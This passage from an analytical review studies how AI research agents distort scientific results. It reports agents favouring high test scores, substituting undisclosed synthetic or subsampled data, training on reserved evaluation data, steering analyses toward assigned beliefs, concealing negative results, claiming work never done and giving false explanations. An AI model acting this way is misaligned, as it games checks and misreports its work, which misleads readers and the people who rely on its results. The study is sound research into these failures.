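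Bao and colleagues ran the classifier on every sentence of the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, published from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no null claim. This share had been falling, which the team tentatively attributes to preregistration and other reforms. It rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the team attributes to language models. The rise was larger in medicine, where AI use is higher.

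The timing of the change is, by itself, weak evidence that AI caused it. Every field got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Medicine and social science differ in many ways besides their use of AI, and two fields are too few to establish that more AI use means fewer null claims. Other things also changed in the same years, including the amount of pandemic research. The detector for AI use checks titles and abstracts for AI as a topic or method, so it can't identify papers that a chatbot helped write.

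Some of the apparent loss of null claims could also be a change of wording. The classifier relies on phrases such as "no effect". If a chatbot rewrites "the drug had no effect on survival" as "survival was comparable in both groups", the classifier may miss the claim. The classifier's 99.5% accuracy was measured on examples that a language model generated, and may be lower on real abstracts.

Clinical trials would allow a better test. Researchers could take trials with a registered primary outcome and a known null result, estimate from the text whether a language model helped write each abstract, and check whether the abstracts that appear to be model-assisted omit the null result more often than the others. Even a clear answer would apply only to people using chatbots as writing aids, and an agent that runs its own experiments might behave differently.

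Bao and colleagues also simulated a field that adopts AI. Their score for the field's net knowledge was 0.76 without suppression of null results and 0.47 with it. The simulation assumes that suppression increases with AI use, so it illustrates the damage if the causal claim is true but adds no evidence for that claim.

### Does the literature explain what agents report?

The evidence for bias in the literature is strong, at least in psychology, social science and medicine, but the evidence that models reproduce it is only suggestive. Models propose few null hypotheses. This could be because they learned from a literature with few null findings, or because their later training rewards helpful, constructive answers. Even an agent that never predicts a null result can still report one when it gets it.

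No one has directly tested the claim that publication bias explains agents' reports. Agents may be imitating the published literature, but they may also be spinning results deliberately or failing to notice that a result is weak. Some evidence also suggests that the training corpus alone is not the explanation, since agents in one experiment reported many unsupported hypotheses once these earned the same credit as supported ones.

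The literature could still mislead an agent that wants to report accurately. Suppose the agent runs a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and the result is null. If the agent had relied on the published record and given the hypothesis an 84% chance of being true, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to just over half, and it would be reasonable to suspect a bug and try again. If it had started at 44%, the rate in registered reports, the chance falls to about 14%, and it would be reasonable to write up the null result. (Neither rate is strictly the share of true hypotheses, but the contrast would be similar with better figures.) An agent that started with the higher estimate would keep running experiments longer, and with enough attempts, one would probably give a positive result by chance.

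An experiment could separate the literature's effect on a model from other influences. Researchers would take two copies of one model and continue training each on a different collection of papers, with the collections matched for topic, length and quality. Null results would make up 5% of the papers in one collection and 50% in the other. Both copies would then get the same instruction training and work as agents on the same tasks, some with a real effect and some where the researchers had made sure there was none. The researchers would mainly measure how often each agent correctly reported that there was no effect. The tasks with real effects would show whether a model had merely learned to report no effect on every task.

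Each copy should also write papers from identical sets of logs, so that differences in the text can't come from the experiments. The researchers should prompt half of the agents to write a compelling paper and give the other half a neutral prompt, to test whether the corpus or the instruction matters more. If one copy reported 45% of the null results correctly and the other 60%, the researchers would need about 175 null tasks per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

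The main weakness is that a little extra training may not undo habits learned from trillions of words, so finding no difference would be inconclusive. A version that needs less compute would keep the model as it is and vary only the papers it retrieves and the examples in its prompt. It would not test what the model learned in pretraining, but researchers could run it on any current model.

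## How the best of many runs becomes the reported result

The number of tries mostly determines how likely a persistent agent is to get a positive result by chance and how much its best score overstates the method.

### How much the search adds

Suppose a new method changes nothing, and the agent tests it at a significance level a, usually 5%. One test gives a false positive with probability a and finds nothing with probability 1 − a. In k independent tests, the agent finds nothing every time with probability (1 − a)^k, so

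Pr(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − a)^k

At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for ten independent tests and 64% for twenty. Half of the false positives in a two-sided test point the wrong way, so an agent that reports only improvements has about a 22% chance of finding a false one in ten tests. Tests that share data tend to give similar results, which lowers the chance further. The chance can never exceed k × a, where k is the number of tests and a is the significance level, so an agent can correct for running many tests by requiring a p-value below a/k, or 0.005 for ten tests at the 5% level. Readers can apply this Bonferroni correction only if the paper reports k.

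Searching also inflates scores when nobody calculates a p-value. Take k equally good runs whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best score falls below a value x only if all k scores do. This happens with probability Φ(z)^k, where z = (x − μ)/σ and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, and its average is

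E(best) = μ + c_k σ, where c_k = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density, the bell curve. For ten runs, c_k is about 1.54, so the best run lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, even though the runs differ only by chance.

| Number tried | Chance of at least one false positive (5% level) | Average lead of the best run over the mean, in standard deviations |
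|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

In the twelve-run example, the nine finished runs average 79.8% with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. The best of nine equally good runs should therefore score about 80.7%, so chance could explain the actual best of 80.9%. Comparing that best run with a single run of the standard recipe is unfair because the new recipe gets nine chances to score high and the standard recipe gets one. If the two recipes were identical, each of the ten runs would be equally likely to score highest, and the best of the nine "new" runs would beat the baseline run 90% of the time.

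One fresh test removes this advantage. Each score is the sum of the run's real quality and some luck, so picking the highest score selects partly for luck. In a new, independent test, the luck is new and averages zero. If the runs are equally good, the winner's expected score in the new test is μ, and its whole lead disappears on average. If quality also varies between runs with variance τ², luck has variance σ², and both are roughly normal, the winner keeps on average τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its lead. A single fresh test is still noisy, but it is no longer biased in the method's favour.

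An agent needs new seeds to show that a training recipe works, but new test examples to show that one particular trained network works. The AI Scientist-v2's repeats with other seeds therefore don't reveal when a program happens to suit the test examples, because the program keeps that advantage every time. If a program's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test examples has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from the choice of examples alone. The best of ten such programs would score about 1.9 points too high if their errors were independent, or 0.6 points with 10,000 examples. In practice the programs get many of the same examples wrong, which makes the inflation smaller.

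### Reversing the test scores

Luo and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 favour strong test scores. They invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have memorised it. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes that either satisfies or breaks a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Both systems ran on their default models, except that the team replaced a discontinued coding model in The AI Scientist-v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

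The team collected 20 full projects carried out by the systems. From each project they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a copy of each set with only the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran the system's internal scoring step ten times on each version, giving 200 choices in each condition. A step that ignored test scores would choose the same way from both versions.

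| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

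Both systems changed their choices, but The AI Scientist-v2 changed much more, going from never choosing the bottom candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory still chose the top candidate more often than any other. The difference may arise because Agent Laboratory's scorer grades candidates one at a time, while The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five side by side, which may make a high test score more noticeable, but nobody has tested this explanation.

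Part of the shift could be reasonable, since a program that does well on validation data and badly on test data may contain a bug, and a careful researcher might avoid it. But a program with poor validation scores and an excellent test score is just as suspicious, and The AI Scientist-v2 chose that one most often. The 200 choices are repeats on 20 projects, so the paper's significance tests overstate the certainty by treating them as independent, though a change from 0% to 49% is large enough that the finding still holds.

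The experiment shows what the selection responds to, but it doesn't measure how inflated the systems' published scores are. With 10,000 test examples, as here, picking the luckiest of five programs would add only a few tenths of a point. The inflation could be larger on small test sets, or where an agent revises its program many times in response to its test scores.

### What Luo and colleagues did not find

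In three other tests, the team looked for cruder forms of cheating and mostly found something else. They used label flipping to detect peeking at the test data, because a system that trained on the flipped test labels could exceed the accuracy ceiling. In twenty runs, Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, with 71% against a ceiling of 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it in five of its twenty runs, once by 0.3 points and four times with scores between 97% and 100%.

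The team found no peeking in the generated code. The high scores came from the undisclosed subsets and made-up datasets mentioned earlier. On a subset, a score slightly above the ceiling could be due to chance, since with 1,000 examples and a 70% ceiling the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points. A score near 100% almost certainly means that the labels were not the ones the system had received. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in a run that scored only 66%. Because that score was below the ceiling, the team could detect the substitution only by inspecting what the system had done. The reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping.

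Twenty clean runs per system don't rule out peeking. A system that peeks in one run out of ten has a 12% chance of completing twenty runs without peeking.

Whether these invented datasets count as fabrication depends on how the word is defined. Shah has called the behaviour misconduct. In the paper, he and his co-authors mostly describe synthetic or subsampled datasets that the systems failed to disclose. They say only once that The AI Scientist-v2 "fabricated or synthesized" data, in cases where its plan hadn't specified a benchmark. The accuracies aren't fabricated, because they came from programs that really ran. They are closer to misattributed, because the system's paper presents a score from one dataset as a score on another. Readers who rely on the score are misled either way. An auditor could catch fabricated scores by comparing the paper with the logged outputs, but misattributed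 scores would match the logs, so the auditor has to check which data the program loaded.

The metric test gave each system two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. The researchers could make either measure look worse by flipping labels among the most varied sequences. A system that reported only the higher score would be reporting selectively.

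Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mainly on the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all twenty runs, including the ten where the colour measure looked better. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in seventeen runs and only the shape measure in the other three. The shape measure looked better in all three, but the difference between three of the ten runs in that condition and none of the ten in the other is well within chance, so this isn't evidence of cherry-picking. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it used neither and reported something else, such as training loss or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but their test compared the two specified measures, so it doesn't show whether the replacements were more flattering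 than both.

The systems had to choose four of twenty datasets for the benchmark test. The researchers gave the datasets random five-letter names to hide their difficulty, but listed the best previous score for each, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in about 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the researchers removed the previous scores. Its figures cover only the third or so of its 1,000 research plans that named any of the datasets.

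The choice of easy datasets came before the experiments, so it wasn't post-hoc selection. It can still produce high accuracies, but it doesn't automatically inflate the gain over earlier work, because earlier scores on easy datasets are high too.

### One dataset, a hundred analyses

Machine learning researchers can usually set aside data for testing, but a social scientist often has a single survey and many defensible ways to analyse it. Each choice of variables, countries, control factors and statistical model is a specification. Trying specifications until one gives a statistically significant result is p-hacking, and a language model can now write and run a new specification in seconds.

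Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied what happens when agents start with an opinion. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two short descriptions of a researcher's beliefs, one for each side, and gave each description to 20 agents. All 160 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, but were not told to reach a particular result.

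Each agent fitted 100 specifications in batches of ten, looking at the results after each batch, and then chose one to report. An independent AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses, and the comparisons below use only those 137.

On immigration, agents assigned opposing beliefs reported average effects 0.020 apart, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The gap in statistical significance was far larger among the agents than among the humans, at about 5.7 compared with 0.6 in z-scores (the estimated effect divided by its standard error). Agents on the other three questions also leaned towards their assigned beliefs.

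In the logs, the two sides had nearly identical results after the first round. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and their final choice widened the gap further. Miao and colleagues call these two steps exploration and selection. On immigration, the most influential choice was whether to measure it by the number of immigrants already in a country or by the number of new arrivals. The first measure tended to give negative effects and the second positive ones. The odds that an agent used new arrivals were about twice as high if it had the pro-immigration description.

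Each agent's reasons sounded reasonable on their own. Two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple model. One accepted it as a consistent finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and proposed a model that adjusts for them. The adjustment was sound, and across all the logged analyses it made a positive result somewhat less likely, so the agent probably didn't choose it because it knew the outcome. The agent's bias affected which results it thought needed more work.

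A list of all hundred specifications would show a reader that the agent had chosen a flattering one. The list would help less if the agent had been biased in which specifications it tried, because the list would then be biased too.

When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the gap fell to 0.008. That remaining gap can only come from searching through noise. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, so much of the disagreement probably arose because different measures of immigration really do give different results, and each side kept the ones it preferred.

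Checking the finished reports would not have caught much of this. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The reviewers didn't agree closely with one another, so a single reviewer's verdict is weak evidence. Like journal readers, they saw a summary of the reported specification but not the other 99.

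The agents in this experiment weren't under pressure to cheat. Miao and colleagues cite two other studies of analyst agents. In those studies, explicit prompting could get an agent to inflate its estimates, while standard wording or a hint about the desired direction shifted results only modestly. A stated belief may be more effective than a hint because it gives the agent a reason to distrust unwelcome results. The instruction to fit a hundred models also gave each agent many results to choose from. An agent that could decide when to stop might have searched less.

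### Estimating the analyses nobody reported

The same team uses agents to estimate what a search could have found. They define the m-value, short for multiverse value, as the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, and t₀ the reported result. Then

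m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

A p-value is based on hypothetical new data analyzed the same way, whereas an m-value is based on hypothetical new analyses of the same data. A result can have both a tiny p-value and a small m-value, meaning it is highly significant but few other reasonable analyses would have produced it.

Human researchers rarely record the other analyses, which makes it hard to find out what they would show. In a procedure that Miao and colleagues call the Agentic Bootstrap, agents with opposing and neutral beliefs produce specifications, and the system logs each one and removes those with major errors. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications, at a cost of about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of all z-scores ran from −5.3 (strongly negative) to 2.9 (significantly positive). Measured in effect sizes,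 this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Measured against this distribution, 13.5% of the human teams' specifications had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Among the statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Significant results are naturally more extreme, so a better baseline for that figure is the 16.7% share among the agents' own significant results. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

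It is also consistent with people and agents having different ideas of a good analysis. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that didn't appear among the agents' specifications. If most agents chose a poor measure and a few experts chose a better one, the experts' results would get the small m-values. The m-value depends on who generates the alternatives and what the reviewer accepts, so a small one can show that a result is unusual but not that it is wrong. Rebuilding the distribution with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4 left 93% of the human results on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This makes it less likely that the m-values reflect the quirks of one model, but they could still reflect habits that both models share.

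The number of specifications also makes the distribution look more precise than it is. Each agent based its later specifications on its earlier results, but the proof that the method estimates m-values accurately assumes independent draws.

### When the labels come from a language model

The search for a favourable result can begin before there are any data to analyse. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by marking whether a political speech uses economic arguments, and then run statistics on the labels. The labels depend on the model, the prompt and the settings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for cases where such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or through manipulation.

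The risk of LLM hacking is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives the wrong conclusion. Its feasibility is whether at least one configuration gives a particular wrong conclusion, the relevant measure if someone is searching for one. To measure both, researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting 13 million labels.

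For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Where there was a true effect, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases and found a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Even without searching across combinations, the larger models gave a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses and the smallest for about half. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in errors, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by writing a better prompt.

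These rates depend on how the team decided which effects were real. They counted an effect as absent if the reference labels gave a p-value above 0.05, so a model whose labels moved the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 was counted as making an error. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses near this threshold, and some of those errors reflect tiny differences in p-value across an arbitrary cutoff. The reversed effects are more serious because they require a significant result in the wrong direction.

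A fresh test is less useful here than against a lucky seed, because a model that regularly mistakes sarcasm for hostility will make the same mistake on new texts, and a false finding based on that mistake will replicate. Correct labels from another source are a better check. Baumann and colleagues found that an analysis based on just 100 human labels had a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. But such a small sample misses many real effects, and statistical corrections that also use the model's labels reduce false positives but miss more real effects. An agent that does its own labelling could try dozens of labelling configurations in an afternoon, and a complete record of its regressions would not reveal this unless it also covered the labelling.

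### When picking the best run is legitimate

Engineers improve programs by trying many things and keeping the best, and the gain can be real. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this gain by giving coding agents the same job repeatedly. The agents received a program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers scored each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw, using the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, they ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each with the same settings.

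The starting program scored 0.715 and the median run 0.741. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median by 0.008, and the best of ten by 0.014. The choice used a separate evaluation set, so the hidden flights were a fresh test, and almost all of the gain remained on them. The formula for the winner's share predicts this, because the standard deviation between runs was about 0.011 and the scoring noise on a million flights was only about 0.0005. Nearly all of the winner's lead was therefore a real difference in quality.

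The winning score is weak evidence of how good the agent is, because the agent's next run is a new draw from the whole distribution. Scores from identical runs of one pairing varied more than the average scores of the six pairings did. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. An agent testing a new training method against a baseline has the same problem. It can be true and useful to report that one program scores 0.77, but false to say that the method does.

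Selection also favours runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs trained on labelled data that the task reserved for evaluation, or computed features from the batch they were supposed to score. These ten included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Those seven were only about 2% of all runs, but a random draw of ten runs would include at least one of them about 20% of the time, and one of them would then have the best score in the draw. Rejecting the rule-breaking runs before choosing lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

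A new test can still be too similar to the old one. The evaluation set and the hidden flights both came from 2006. On a million flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code. The 2006 result wasn't due to chance, but the 2007 test is closer to what an airline would want, which is to predict next year's delays.

Reporting the best of many runs misleads readers when a paper claims more than the search supports and omits the information they need to account for the selection. An agent can avoid this by choosing a run on validation data and testing it once, by reporting how many runs it did and their results, or by preregistering how it will choose the result to report. Without any of these, readers can't tell whether a good result came from the method or from luck.

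Reporting the average alongside the best run takes little space, as the abstract of *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's agents tuned neural networks that solve equations from physics. In one task, the abstract reports that the error in quantities that should stay constant fell about 325-fold in a selected run and more than 100-fold on average over repeated starts. The paper's list of highlights gives only the larger figure, though it does say "selected". Together, the two figures show that the improvement is large even on average and that the best run overstates it about threefold.

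Disclosing the size of the search is hard because someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. In the same system, an idea that still has no working code after ten tries stays in the full log but doesn't count towards the run budget, and the agent that proposes new ideas never sees it. A paper that reported the budget accurately would therefore understate the number of ideas the system had tried.

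The number of failures matters most when people use successes to judge how good agents are at research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, raises this problem with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people and agents compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. The public record contains only ideas that worked. That is enough to decide who is fastest, since anyone can rerun the winning code, but it doesn't show whether an agent that contributed three improvements tried five ideas or five thousand.

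## How the write-up departs from the results

An agent can run every planned experiment, record the numbers correctly and still write a misleading paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent choose its own questions within a broad area, and reported all five papers it produced. A reviewer agent running on a different model recomputed the results behind each first draft and got the same numbers every time. Its main objections were to the conclusions the first agent had drawn from them.

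### Forms of spin in agent papers

In medicine, researchers can hide a failed main outcome by dropping it, adding a new outcome that succeeded, or presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies these tactics as misleading reporting, following Yavchitz and colleagues. Agents can also report their estimates selectively. One of Fujimura's papers was about how to place training points so that a map picks up small wetlands. The agent had four estimates of the gain, from different splits of the data. Its draft abstract led with the largest and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. After the review, the agent restored those conditions and reported that the gain did not transfer reliably between projects.

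A write-up can also present a failure as a partial success. Another of the papers tested whether embeddings of satellite images (lists of numbers that summarise each image) help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. Adding them to ordinary terrain and water data seemed to improve the matching, but in the agent's planned control, shuffled embeddings changed the results by about as much as the real ones. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify its claim, but its draft abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule. In the revision, it wrote that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

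Agents often respond to an obstacle by doing a smaller or simpler experiment. In one of the projects that Trehan and Chopra abandoned, the agent was supposed to combine a published world model with tree-search planning. It ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps and decided to switch to a simpler, standard method. Such a change is harmless if the paper discloses it, but agents often describe the work they had planned instead of the work they did. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 agent-written papers, and 68 of the papers contained false claims of completed work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues give typical examples from the same benchmark in *Beyond fabrication* (2026). One agent claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when it had run nine.

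Sometimes an agent identifies a serious problem with its result but leaves it out of the abstract. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that compared two ways of forecasting how much heating and cooling buildings need. It reported that a simple, interpretable model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a forecast that repeats the last value.

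Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks built from published papers. A judge agent then examined the code, logs and report from each of the 800 projects.

| Problem found by the judge | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in self-review but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Described a method that the code did not implement | 72.1% |
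| Replaced the required measure with an easier one | 68.1% |
| Omitted a critical limitation | 62.2% |

These rates may be too high. The judge had to cover every stage of each project, and an automatic checker sent back analyses that lacked depth, which may have encouraged the judge to find faults. On 50 projects that human experts also labelled, about 15% of the judge's findings didn't match theirs, and Fei and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each type of problem. Spin is also common in medical research, where manual audits cited in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* found it in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. The definitions and judges in the two fields differ too much to say whether agents are worse.

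Agents don't always make their results look better than they are. In the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents replaced their more marketable claims with negative results.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Invention of results varied much more between models than overclaiming did. Fei and colleagues' judge found invented results in 3 of 100 projects with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max, while overclaiming was among the ten most common problems for every model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in an LLM judge's verdicts on the *Into the Unknown* papers, which it had marked against a list of integrity criteria. The papers failed criteria comparing their description with the code 52% of the time, and criteria on hard-coded results 1% of the time.

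The same judge recorded selective reporting on only 5% of the relevant criteria, compared with the 78% that Fei and colleagues found for overclaiming and concealment. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Fei and colleagues counted a whole project if the problem appeared anywhere in it, and their category includes exaggerated claims as well as missing results.

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included many claims that an automatic checker had already matched to a source. After correcting for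 this, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong place. Some of the examples are easy to imagine in a rushed human paper:

| What the agent reported | What the number was in its files |
|---|---|
| Error of the proposed method, 0.045 | The standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of the proposed method, 0.9992 | The fidelity of the baseline |
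| Average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| Extra circuit operations, a factor of 1.57 | A computing time of 1.57 seconds |

The last example could be a coincidence. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented value will often match one of them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the final digits of reported numbers, about 87% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. At that rate, even if all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 46 would have matched by chance, close to the 47 that did. The altered values stayed close to real results, so they may match more often than invented ones would. Still, the count alone isn't enough to show that most of the numbers were misattributed. The type of entry each number matched is better evidence, since a baseline's score is a much more plausible source for a wrong number than a timer. The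 team says only a few matches were to unrelated lines.

The labels have weaknesses too. Two members of the research team labelled the claims, but only one covered the whole sample. They agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled, after the first annotator had revised four labels to fit the written rules.

Searching the agent's files for a number can catch an invented one, but it won't catch a misattributed one, because that number is in the files. In the labelled samples, 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims passed such a search. An auditor therefore has to check which run produced the number and whether the paper describes that run.

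Misattribution and fabrication also require different kinds of prevention. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents store each result under a clear description and have a program insert it into the paper, so that the agent never retypes it. This should prevent most copying errors, though an agent could still choose the wrong entry. It would do little to stop an agent willing to invent results, since the agent could write the invented value into the results file. The team treats misattribution as a problem of record-keeping and fabrication as a question of intent, but the two can overlap. Giving the proposed method the baseline's score may be a slip, but carelessness would be a poor explanation if such slips usually favoured the proposed method.

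Newer models may make fewer of these errors. Fei and colleagues doubt that stronger models will stop making unsupported claims, but they didn't test GPT-6 Astra. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra's papers failed none of the criteria that compared the description with the code, while papers by six of the nine agents failed 56% to 84% of them. This result calls for caution because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, although it passed twice as many papers overall.

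### A correct result with the wrong explanation

An agent can also report the right number from the right run and give a false reason for it. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling muons from electrons. In a simulation, the particles pass a light detector buried in ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish the two particles at distances between 10 and 25 metres.

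The share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one is one measure that separates the particles. It is higher for muons because light from one short stretch of a muon's straight track reaches the detector almost together. The standard deviation of the arrival times barely separates the particles at 10 metres.

Eulig ran the task 28 times, 20 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight times with two Gemini 2.5 models. In seven runs (four with Claude and three with Gemini), the agent reached a result that held up on the data it cited but explained the result with physics that its own data contradicted. Four of the seven agents stated a general rule that failed at one of the distances they tested. The other three limited their claims to certain distances but were wrong about why their measure worked.

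In one attempt, Eulig had planted a false hint that electrons produce more early light. The Claude agent checked the hint against its data and rejected it, as did the other four Claude agents that received it. But this agent then failed to test its own claims. It chose the spread of arrival times as its main measure, claiming that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early-light measure as unreliable, even though its table showed a higher value for muons at all three distances.

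The three agents that limited their claims about where the measure worked still gave a false explanation of why it worked. They all counted the photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's duration, instead of within a fixed time. At 10 metres, electrons scored 0.92 and muons 0.69, which the agents took to mean that electrons give a sharper early burst. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a very late one, which stretched the duration and put most of the other photons in its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

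Seven in 28 understates the problem in one respect, because in only 14 of the attempts did an agent choose a measure and explain it without being given the answer. In seven of the others, Eulig had given the agent the correct measure and the physics behind it, and in the remaining seven the agent did not explain its final choice. The agent's own data did not support its explanation in eight of the 14 attempts. These were the original seven and one that Eulig counted separately because its result also failed. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate, it covers one physics problem, and Eulig did all the coding alone.

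Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction and testing that prediction under conditions the agent hadn't used as support. This test exposed the four false general rules, and recalculating the early-light measure exposed the other three errors. Eulig designed both checks after finding the errors, so their success rate on new cases is unknown. Even a correct prediction wouldn't prove the mechanism, since a wrong explanation can predict the right direction.

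### A non-significant result is not proof of no effect

At 25 metres, the detector catches only about four photons per event. Even with roughly 500 events for each particle, the early-light measure averaged 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, a difference smaller than its standard error. The data are too noisy to tell whether the measure works at that distance, and Eulig recommends collecting more events.

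Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect is the opposite error to spinning it as a success. The agent that tried six signals and declared a useful detector impossible made a version of this error. *Agon* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a research system gets one negative result, concludes that the idea is infeasible and stops, even though a subtle bug is the more likely explanation.

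Suppose a new method scores 0.8 points higher than the baseline, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 3.7, and a difference of one point in either direction would matter. The difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.59), but the interval includes both a loss of two points and a gain of more than three. The result is inconclusive, and claiming that the method has no effect is as unsupported as claiming that it helps.

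To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference and asks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. If d is the observed difference and s its standard error, the usual procedure calculates

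z₁ = (d + Δ)/s and z₂ = (d − Δ)/s

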